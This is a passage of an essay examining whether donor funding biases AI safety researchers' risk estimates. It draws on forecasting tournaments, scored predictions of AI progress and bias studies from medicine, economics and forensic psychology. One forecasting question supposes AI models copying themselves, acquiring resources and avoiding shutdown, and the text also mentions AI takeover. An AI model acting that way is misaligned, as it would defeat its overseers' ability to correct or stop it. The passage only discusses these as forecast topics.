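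Participants gave more mundane explanations. In the forum discussion of the results, one said that comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects and that calls would have worked better. Another said they had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Their team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames. A commenter also noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people who were supposed to do the persuading had left.

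Some of the participants who stayed were out of practice at arguing with skeptics. One later wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people thought recent progress was hype. He was "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed with them.

Another result from the tournament makes reading about AI look less important. A commenter pointed out that the nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The AI experts' estimate for AI was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. The two gaps are almost the same in proportion, though the AI gap is much larger in percentage points. Reading essays about AI can't explain why nuclear experts worry more than superforecasters about nuclear war. Perhaps people who choose to study a danger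 usually rate it higher than generalists do, or superforecasters give low estimates for anything unprecedented.

Another possibility is a shared community. Effective altruists have long promoted work on all these risks, and 42% of the experts had attended one of their meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants' estimates for AI, biological and nuclear risks were also correlated, which would fit either a general disposition to see the world as dangerous or a community whose members read about every kind of catastrophe.

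Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy endorsed the tournament in the recruitment post. He wrote that his organisation had not funded it, but that he expected to fund later forecasting work on existential risk.

### Eight weeks with the sceptics

Open Philanthropy paid for the follow-up. Its organisers brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the full account in their report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

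The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and defended their forecasts well. The organisers chose another 11 people whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder, helped to choose this second group by recommending candidates, and the organisers then looked more widely for safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

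Open Philanthropy also helped to choose the reading. The organisers asked the sceptics to read the *Most Important Century* series by Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, and other material that its staff recommended. Most of the sceptics attended three hour-long sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The project closely matches the proposed test, in which outsiders get the reading that people in the field have already done.

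| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates did not move in a consistent direction, as their median rose and their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing mistake. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but only 8% in log-odds, and nearly all of the narrowing in percentage points came from the change in the concerned group's median.

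Little of that was due to the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the response of governments and the public to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, just before the project began, and politicians were starting to discuss regulation. One of the other three cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another now thought it somewhat more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the last gave no reason.

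Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone to list the best arguments on each side, the two groups produced similar lists. The sceptics could explain that AI systems with many different goals might seek power, and the concerned participants that killing every human is very difficult. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

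People seem to rarely change their minds in adversarial collaborations, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked participating scholars whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

### What would change their minds

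Most of the project went into looking for "cruxes", questions that the world would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and the estimate they would then hold. The estimate they would hold after a no follows from these, because a consistent person's current estimate must be the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities:

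P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe | no)

For example, one question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their own risk estimates. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6% if it happened. To be consistent, someone with those answers would have to raise their estimate to about 30% if it didn't.

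By the same equation, someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 2% chance to ever holding an estimate of 5%. A consistent sceptic must therefore expect not to be persuaded, however good the arguments are. The sceptic may be right, but an experiment on people with such low estimates will usually find that their estimates change little.

One of the best questions for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would have raised their risk estimate to 1% if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

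The longer-term forecasts were closer in some ways. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in nearly all economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They disagreed much more about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

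Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments as a way of forecasting anything and wanted demonstrations. Since much of the reading on AI risk consists of these arguments, it will convince people who already trust arguments of this kind.

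Each group's most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was the question about alignment researchers, which would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mainly treat a change of mind among trusted peers as a sign of new evidence, though some may just conform. Under either explanation, funding could affect estimates without anyone feeling pressure, because a grant that moves someone into an office full of safety researchers also changes whose opinions they trust.

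### Brief exposure and years in the field

These studies are fairly strong evidence that spending a few hours or weeks on the arguments does not bring a typical sceptic's estimates into line with a typical safety researcher's. They count against the belief, common among people worried about AI, that outsiders would agree if they did the reading. They also count against the criticism that a donor-funded introductory course is enough to produce a believer.

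The experiments provide much less evidence about the effect of spending years in the field. Suppose working in AI safety raises a person's estimate steadily in log-odds, from 5% to 25% over five years. After eight weeks, the estimate would be 5.3%. No study with 22 participants could detect such a change, and people in the field would barely notice it in themselves. The real process may well be faster at first, as the Harvard newcomers' answers suggest, but the experiments do little to rule out a slow one.

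The samples were also unusual, in opposite ways. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had already spent four months debating existential risk in the tournament and still put it below 1%. Anyone the tournament had persuaded would not have qualified, so the collaboration tested the arguments on people who had already heard them and not been convinced. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and was probably easier to persuade than most people. Applicants to a safety course or fellowship are likely to resemble that audience more than the sceptics, so the network's money could still change the views of the people it reaches.

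A fellowship also differs from all these experiments because it gives people new colleagues and the prospect of a career as well as something to read. The sceptics argued with safety researchers for a few hours a week and had nothing to gain from agreeing with them, so their steady estimates are not evidence of how people respond to social or career pressure. If fellows do become more worried, the arguments may be the smallest cause, and a study would have to vary fellows' colleagues and career prospects to find out.

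A failure to persuade does not show which side was right. A sceptic who is still unpersuaded after 80 hours may have found a flaw in the case for AI risk, or may be too attached to the idea that the world changes slowly. Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that participants had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all.

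## Whose dated predictions have come true

If safety researchers give earlier timelines because they know more about AI, their past predictions should have been more accurate than other people's, whereas if money or selection biased them, their predictions should have been too early. The main estimates can't be checked yet, since the safety leaders' median date for AGI was 2033 and the machine learning authors' date for HLMI was 2047. But people on both sides have also made narrower predictions, and the dates for some of those have passed.

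One missed prediction is weak evidence of a bias towards early dates, because about half of the events someone gives a 50% chance should fail to happen. The bias would only show over many predictions, if clearly fewer than half of the events a group gave a 50% chance of happening by now had happened.

### The 2016 survey, scored in 2023

In 2016 AI Impacts asked published machine learning researchers when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* (2023), a blog post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared the answers with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023. It counted 10 completed tasks, while the researchers' answers had implied about nine.

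The post also gives the forecasts a Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Through early 2023, the respondents scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long. Earlier dates would also have made their forecasts less accurate, with a score of 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long.

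These scores depend on some debatable verdicts. The author reversed two of them after a reader objected, which changed the main score from 0.19 to 0.21. Accepting that AI could write a good school essay would have raised it to 0.24. The post also probably understated AI progress, because it counted only public achievements although the survey had asked what was feasible.

The respondents were less successful at predicting which tasks would come first. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics. They gave a 50% chance that AI could fold laundry as well as a person within 5.5 years, but according to the post, no lab had shown this after 6.5 years. The median forecast was more than ten years for only four tasks. Two of these were matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students (35 years), and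 proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals (50 years).

### The 2023 survey, three years on

The 2023 survey repeated the 32 tasks and added seven. Each date below is the year when a task's chance of being feasible reaches 50% in the combined answers. The dates come from Grace and colleagues, except the one for fiction, which comes from the AI Impacts blog.

| Task | 50% date | What the wording requires | December 2026 |
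|---|---|---|---|
| Payment processing website | By 2028 | Build it from specifications without more human input | Very probably met |
| Fine-tuning an open language model | By 2028 | Improve a chosen test score after a one-sentence instruction | Very probably met |
| Bestselling fiction | About 2030 | Good enough for the New York Times list | Hard to judge |
| Putnam competition | By 2033 | Do as well as the best human entrants | Very probably met |
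| Theorems for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Prove them routinely and autonomously, and think of them too | Partly met |
| Long-unsolved mathematical problem | 2050 | Solve one from a list without more human input | Met |

The verdicts on the two software tasks are based on AI's general ability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR found that public models can complete half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Either task could fit into that time, so the respondents' dates for them were at most a little late.

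Their forecast for the unsolved problem was much less accurate. The survey gave the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, as examples of what would count. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, 24 years before the 50% date. The survey's wording excludes proofs to which people contributed, but the forecast was still far off even if that rules out the Riemann proof. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input. That hypothesis, about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, had been open for more than two decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, found wider success, counting 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as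 resolved within six months.

AI has only partly met the survey's task of proving theorems for top journals, because the task also requires the AI to think of the theorems. People had already posed the Riemann hypothesis and the other famous problems. Most mathematicians would call proving other people's conjectures the harder part of the task.

Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it solved the unsolved mathematics problem. It is hard to judge whether AI can write one yet, because whether a book becomes a bestseller depends on publicity and the author's fame as well as on the writing. Even if it already can, AI didn't need another twenty years to solve the mathematics problem.

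Among 39 tasks, a few misses as large as 24 years are normal. If someone gives an event a 50% chance of happening within 27 years, and thinks it equally likely in each year until it happens, the chance that it happens within the first three years is 1 − 0.5^(3/27), or about 7%. The respondents may also not have thought very hard about distant dates. Their combined date for machines that do every task better than human workers was three years earlier than their date for solving one old mathematical problem. This is odd, though not strictly a contradiction, since hardly any human worker can solve a Millennium Prize problem.

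### Superforecasters and subject experts

Superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions at the same time in the 2022 persuasion tournament, so their predictions can be compared. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

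If each question is treated as a yes-or-no forecast of the actual outcome, its contribution to the Brier score is (1 − p)².

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
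| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

The experts' forecasts were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters', though both groups did far worse than someone who had said 50% every time. Both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. This counts against the idea that enthusiasm made the experts' dates too early, at least for these tests. The experts had closer ties to effective altruism, and so to the funding network, than the superforecasters did, but the results don't show who had a grant.

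However, the comparison favours people who expect rapid progress, because all four events were cases of it. Someone who had given every claim of rapid progress a 100% probability would have scored a perfect 0. Questions on which progress was slow are also needed to distinguish knowledge from enthusiasm.

The tournament also included dated predictions about climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, which made their predictions more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

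That pattern is consistent with people tending to enter fields whose technology excites them. It doesn't rule out that the AI experts also knew more, since the climate questions tested other specialists. Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own subjects were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

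### Questions from the expert panel

Few of the LEAP panel's forecasts have come due. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI model would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a skilled person takes. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR had already credited an Anthropic model with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

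METR has since estimated that such task lengths double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the figure would pass 3.5 hours within three weeks and reach about 14 hours by the end of December. The extrapolation is rough because METR has also changed its tasks, but all three groups' forecasts were probably much too low. Experts and superforecasters missed by almost the same amount, so this question can't show which group knows more.

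LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the panel's experts also gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. They gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A proof now exists, and if that is enough to resolve the question, the 10% looks badly wrong, with a Brier score of 0.81. However, some panellists gave low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If the question depends on the award, the official answer for 2027 will be no, and the experts' Brier score would be 0.01.

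Amateur forecasters came closer than machine learning authors. Metaculus (2024), a public forecasting site, asked when AI would settle a Millennium Prize problem on its own and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer was December 2033, about 17 years earlier than the machine learning authors' date for a problem of this kind. Only 14 people had answered, and they answered at least a year after the machine learning authors, when AI was already better at mathematics.

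### Early and late misses by safety researchers

A few forecasts by people in or near the funding network were precise enough to check. In February 2022, Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI forecast whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Open Philanthropy has funded both organisations. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, both low odds for something that happened. Christiano's figure was close to the tournament experts' 8.6%, and Yudkowsky's was higher than those of both tournament groups.

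In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by people from the safety field, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the middle of 2025. This was too high, as the best standard scores that August were just under 75%. The scenario's more dramatic events are set in 2027 and later, so nobody can check them yet.

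A third forecast has turned out about right, though not everyone agrees. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in October 2025, compared AI models with superforecasters at predicting world events. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and expected the best model to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Outside the network, the statistician Nate Silver had predicted that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two.

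In 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the models kept improving. The objection is fair, and a new contest in which people and models answer the same questions at the same time would settle it. Both organizations have an interest in the result, because Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and the institute made the projection and runs the test.

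One of these forecasts was too late, one was too early and one was about right, which doesn't suggest a consistent push towards early dates. They are also a poor sample, since people remember striking or controversial forecasts. A proper test would need every dated forecast that grantees made and a comparison group that answered the same questions on the same day.

### How much a good record can prove

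A bias can make a group's predictions more accurate. Suppose all researchers would predict some achievement for 2040 if funding had no influence, but funding leads grantees to predict 2032, and the achievement comes in 2026. The grantees are off by six years and the others by 14, so the grantees look better informed, even though funding caused the whole difference. A good record can therefore refute the charge that grantees' dates were too early, but it can't show that funding had no effect on those dates.

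The outcomes are also too closely related to count as four separate results. AI did better than expected on all four of the tournament's AI questions largely because language models improved quickly, so a group that expected this would have done well on all of them. The experts' whole advantage could therefore come from lucky guesses about one trend. Predicting faster progress has not always helped, since earlier dates would have made the 2016 survey's forecasts worse for its first six and a half years.

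Someone who is right about what AI can do may still be wrong about whether it will kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. If the people who worry most about AI did so because they understood the world better, one would expect the more accurate participants to be more worried. But only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and with so few questions, accuracy scores depend partly on luck, which would hide a modest correlation.

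Another reason to doubt that forecasting skill will settle the dispute over risk is that the two sides of the adversarial collaboration disagreed enormously about the risk even though they largely agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2100. Better forecasts of AI's abilities can't remove that kind of disagreement.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will again be less wrong, with a Brier score of 0.83 against the superforecasters' 0.98. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01, so the question will hardly distinguish between them.

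## What studies in medicine, forensic science and economics found

A record of predictions can show whether grantees were right, but not what they would have predicted without their grants. Researchers in other fields have faced the same problem when studying doctors, central bank economists and expert witnesses. Their study designs differ mainly in how well they separate a payer's influence on people from the payer choosing people who already agreed with it.

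| Design, weakest first | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of authors' financial ties | Whether ties and conclusions go together | Payers may pick people who already agree with them |
| Regression that controls for study quality | Whether measured differences explain the link | Earlier beliefs, which nobody measured |
| Comparison of institutions, with career records | Whether people who reach convenient conclusions do better | Believers may choose to work there |
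| Random assignment to a payer | Whether working for a payer changes conclusions | Whether money, loyalty or the payer's arguments caused the change |

### Doctors with ties to drug companies

In the mid-1990s doctors disagreed about the safety of calcium-channel antagonists, a class of drugs for high blood pressure. In *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) classified 70 articles from the debate as supportive, neutral or critical, and asked the articles' authors about their links to drug companies. Among supportive authors, 96% had a financial tie to a maker of these drugs, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critical ones.

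The survey can't show whether the ties or the opinions came first. A company that needs a conference speaker will probably invite a doctor who already likes its drug, so the doctor's fee will be correlated with a favourable opinion that it didn't cause.

It is also unclear whether it mattered which company an author had ties to. All the supportive authors had a tie to some drug company, as did 67% of neutral authors and 43% of critical ones. Nearly everyone with a tie to any drug company had one to a maker of the disputed drugs, so the survey can't distinguish doctors whom those makers had won over from doctors who were friendly to drug companies in general. A survey that only found higher risk estimates among AI safety grantees than among other researchers would have the same weaknesses.

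### Controlling for the quality of the work

Funded authors might reach different conclusions because they do better or worse research. Barnes and Bero (1998) tested this in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, using 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

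Barnes and Bero then ran a regression that controlled for each article's quality, topic, year of publication and peer review status. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were still 88 times as high for authors with industry ties, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported this as "88 times more likely", which confuses odds with probability, since 94% is only about seven times 13%. The difference is still very large, and the controls explain very little of it, since the odds ratio without them is 94.

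But a regression on published articles can't show what the scientists believed before they were funded, even if it controls for the articles' quality. A tobacco company had a strong reason to look for scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful. Tobacco is also an extreme case, because the industry's survival depended heavily on one question.

Drug trials are probably more typical. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Differences on standard checks for bias, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, did not explain the gap.

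Companies may pay for large trials only when they already have good reason to think a drug works, which would be harmless. They may also compare the drug with a weak rival, a more harmful practice that a standard check can miss. The review also found that sponsored studies were 17% less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their results, although this estimate comes from only six papers and has a confidence interval of 2% to 30%. Neither practice explains this finding, because a better drug or a weaker rival should improve the results and the conclusions together. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when researchers interpret their findings, which is relevant to AI risk estimates because they are almost entirely interpretation.

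The review gives no good measure of how far sponsorship moves an estimate. Nineteen of the papers examined the size of treatment effects, but they reported their data too differently for Lundh and colleagues to combine the results. Classifying results as favourable or unfavourable is enough to detect a bias, but someone who wants to correct a 25% risk estimate for a funding effect needs to know how many percentage points to subtract.

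### Central banks that judge their own policy

Quantitative easing (QE) is a policy in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds, mainly to stimulate the economy. Much of the research on whether it works comes from economists at the banks that use it. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared central bankers' and academics' estimates of QE's effects in 54 papers on the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area.

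On average, the papers found that bond purchases worth 1% of a country's GDP raised output by 0.24% at the peak. After controlling for the country, the number of authors and their experience, the estimated effect was about 0.15 percentage points higher in papers written entirely by central bankers than in papers with no central bank authors. All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. Central bankers also described their findings with more positive adjectives, even when the effects were equally large.

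Fabo and colleagues also followed the central bankers' careers. They ranked job titles on a six-step scale and looked at each author's next change of job or title after a paper came out. An author whose estimated effect on output was one standard deviation larger rose about half a step further, or half the distance from economist to senior economist.

This career evidence is suggestive but weak. It covers 27 people, some with more than one paper, and the link disappears when the analysis includes authors with no recorded career change within five years. Authors who found larger effects on inflation did not have significantly better career outcomes. Employees who care enough about a bank to make its policy look good may also work harder, and could be promoted for that instead.

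The president of Germany's Bundesbank publicly opposed QE, and Bundesbank papers put the peak effect on output 0.88 percentage points below the academics' average. Papers from other central banks in the euro area put it 0.44 points above that average. These figures are for whole programmes, whose average effect was 1.57%. If that pattern is real, central bankers' findings depend on what their own managers think rather than on a general liking for central bank policies. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output.

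Managers at central banks have the opportunity to influence research. Fabo and colleagues surveyed heads of research at 54 central banks, and 24 replied. At nine of those 24 banks, managers review every paper before its release, though many of them may only be trying to improve it. Fabo and colleagues say self-selection may also explain part of the gap, since economists who believe in policy may go to work for central banks while sceptics stay at universities, but they have no direct evidence on how much it explains.

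The size of the gap is disputed. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, pointed out that a few very large estimates, all from papers with a high share of central bank authors, had a big influence on the averages. They reran the comparison with methods that give such outliers less weight. In one version, the difference in the standardised peak effect on output fell from 0.16 percentage points to 0.06. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of their 24 regressions using these methods.

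In reply, Fabo and colleagues argued that the outliers should keep their full weight because the papers reporting them had appeared in good journals and senior central bankers had cited several of them in speeches. In a new analysis, central bankers' estimates of the effect on output were also higher across the whole range, from the smallest to the largest, though most of these differences were not statistically significant.

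Both sides have a personal interest in the matter. Weale and Wieladek wrote one of the 54 papers while working at the Bank of England, and Wieladek co-wrote two others. Fabo works at Slovakia's central bank and his co-author Ľuboš Pástor is on its board, so they were criticising their own profession.

The reply is convincing on one point. If an institution influences its researchers by encouraging an occasional very high estimate, a method that discounts such estimates will miss the influence. But a handful of papers can also be unusual for reasons unrelated to their authors' employer, and 54 papers are too few to tell which explanation is right. The same argument could easily arise over estimates of AI risk, since a few grantees who say 90% would raise their group's mean much more than its median.

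### Experts assigned to a side at random

American courts sometimes decide whether to keep a sex offender locked up after his sentence ends. Each side can hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to score the offender on standard tests. These include the Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R), which runs from 0 to 40 and requires considerable judgement, and the Static-99R, which relies more on facts such as past convictions.

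*Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (2009) compared scores from opposing experts in real cases. The differences were often larger than expected from the tests' manuals, and often favoured the side that had hired the expert. On the PCL-R, the gap between the two sides' averages was more than 0.83 standard deviations.

Lawyers choose their experts, however, and could have picked people whose views already suited them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that only an experiment could distinguish this selection from a change in the experts' opinions after a side hired them.

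*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) describes an experiment in which 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same offenders from the same files. The researchers told some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence.

According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered experts from 15 states free training in the two tests if they agreed to come back and score files for what they were told was a real legal case, at $100 a file. When the experts returned, a retired lawyer posing as the prosecutor or the defence attorney spent 15 minutes giving them that side's view of the case. Most experts earned $400, whichever side they thought they were on. Only four guessed that the case was invented.

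On the three main files, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Normal disagreement would produce this in fewer than 3% of pairs. The largest gap between the groups' averages on any file was 0.85 standard deviations. The effect was smaller on the Static-99R, where experts have less room for judgement.

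This experiment matters more than the other studies for a question about AI funders. It assigned experts to sides at random, so neither self-selection nor the payer's choice of experts can explain the difference. The experts were also judging risk, specifically how dangerous a person was, rather than how well a drug or policy had worked.

At its largest, the gap was about as big as in real cases, even though no lawyer had picked the experts for their opinions. Selection also happens in this profession, but it seems fairly mild. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which side they would work for in death penalty cases. About two thirds (68%) would accept work from the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would accept none. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and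 they were the most opposed to the death penalty. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence, so self-selection affected mainly one side.

Random assignment doesn't explain why the experts' scores moved. Both sides paid the same, so the amount of money can't explain the difference. The experts may have hoped for more work, felt loyal to a team or believed what the lawyer told them. In the terms used for AI researchers, the experiment didn't separate persuasion from pressure. It also had no group working for a neutral party, so the gap could have come from either side or both.

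The experts did not notice the effect in themselves. When Murrie and Boccaccini later asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias, people in public jobs named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. In fact, the experts' experience and specialty made no difference to the effect. Grantees who say funding has not affected their judgement may well be right, but their statements are weak evidence of it.

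A biased expert's scores can still show how cases rank against each other. Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct*, studied 38 detained offenders whom both state and defense experts had scored. The two sides' scores predicted later misconduct about equally well. On either side's scores, an offender who later misbehaved ranked above one who did not roughly 70% of the time. Grantees' rankings of AI dangers by size might similarly be useful even if funding had raised all their estimates.

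### Later experiments

Later tests have found smaller or less consistent effects. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reviews experiments on cases of suspected child abuse. One team found that letters from the defence or the prosecution changed people's judgements, but another team using the same letters did not.

Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment used 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, telling them that they had been hired by the defence, the court or a lawyer for the alleged victim. Everyone then read the same ambiguous file and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the allegation was to be true. The average estimate was about 27 in the group assigned to the alleged victim's lawyer and 20 in the group assigned to the defence. The differences among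 the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

This failure to replicate is only limited evidence against the American result. A gap of 7 points is about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly half the largest gap in the American experiment. With some 50 people in each group, the study would miss an effect of that size about half the time. The stakes were also much lower, since participants received a voucher for €5 or €7 and more than half were students. The people working for the defence did put significantly more weight on evidence against the child's account than those working for the victim's lawyer.

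Half the participants used a structured method, comparing every piece of evidence with three rival explanations. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they emphasised. The earlier experiments had asked people to consider other explanations, with little or no success. Asking grantees to think hard about the opposite view is therefore unlikely to remove a funding effect.

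Allegiance also seems to depend on how clear the evidence is. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises an experiment on police interviews with children. Despite the article's title, the researchers concluded that the hiring side is more likely to influence experts when the evidence is not blatantly flawed. That makes sense, since experts on both sides can see that a terrible interview is worthless.

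Experts can also favour a side without changing a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of how evaluators present their results. Those who worked for the prosecution were more likely to prefer reporting the chance of reoffending within ten years, while those who worked for the defence were more likely to prefer the five-year figure. Both figures can be correct, but the ten-year one is higher and sounds more alarming. An AI researcher can similarly choose whether to give the risk by 2040 or by 2100, and whether to include disempowerment as well as extinction.

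### Why a donor may be different

The best reason not to apply the results from medicine to the funding network is that the funders have different incentives. A drug company makes money when a study favours its drug, whereas a philanthropist who pays for AI safety research has nothing to sell, and an exaggerated risk estimate would lead the donor to waste money that could have gone to malaria nets.

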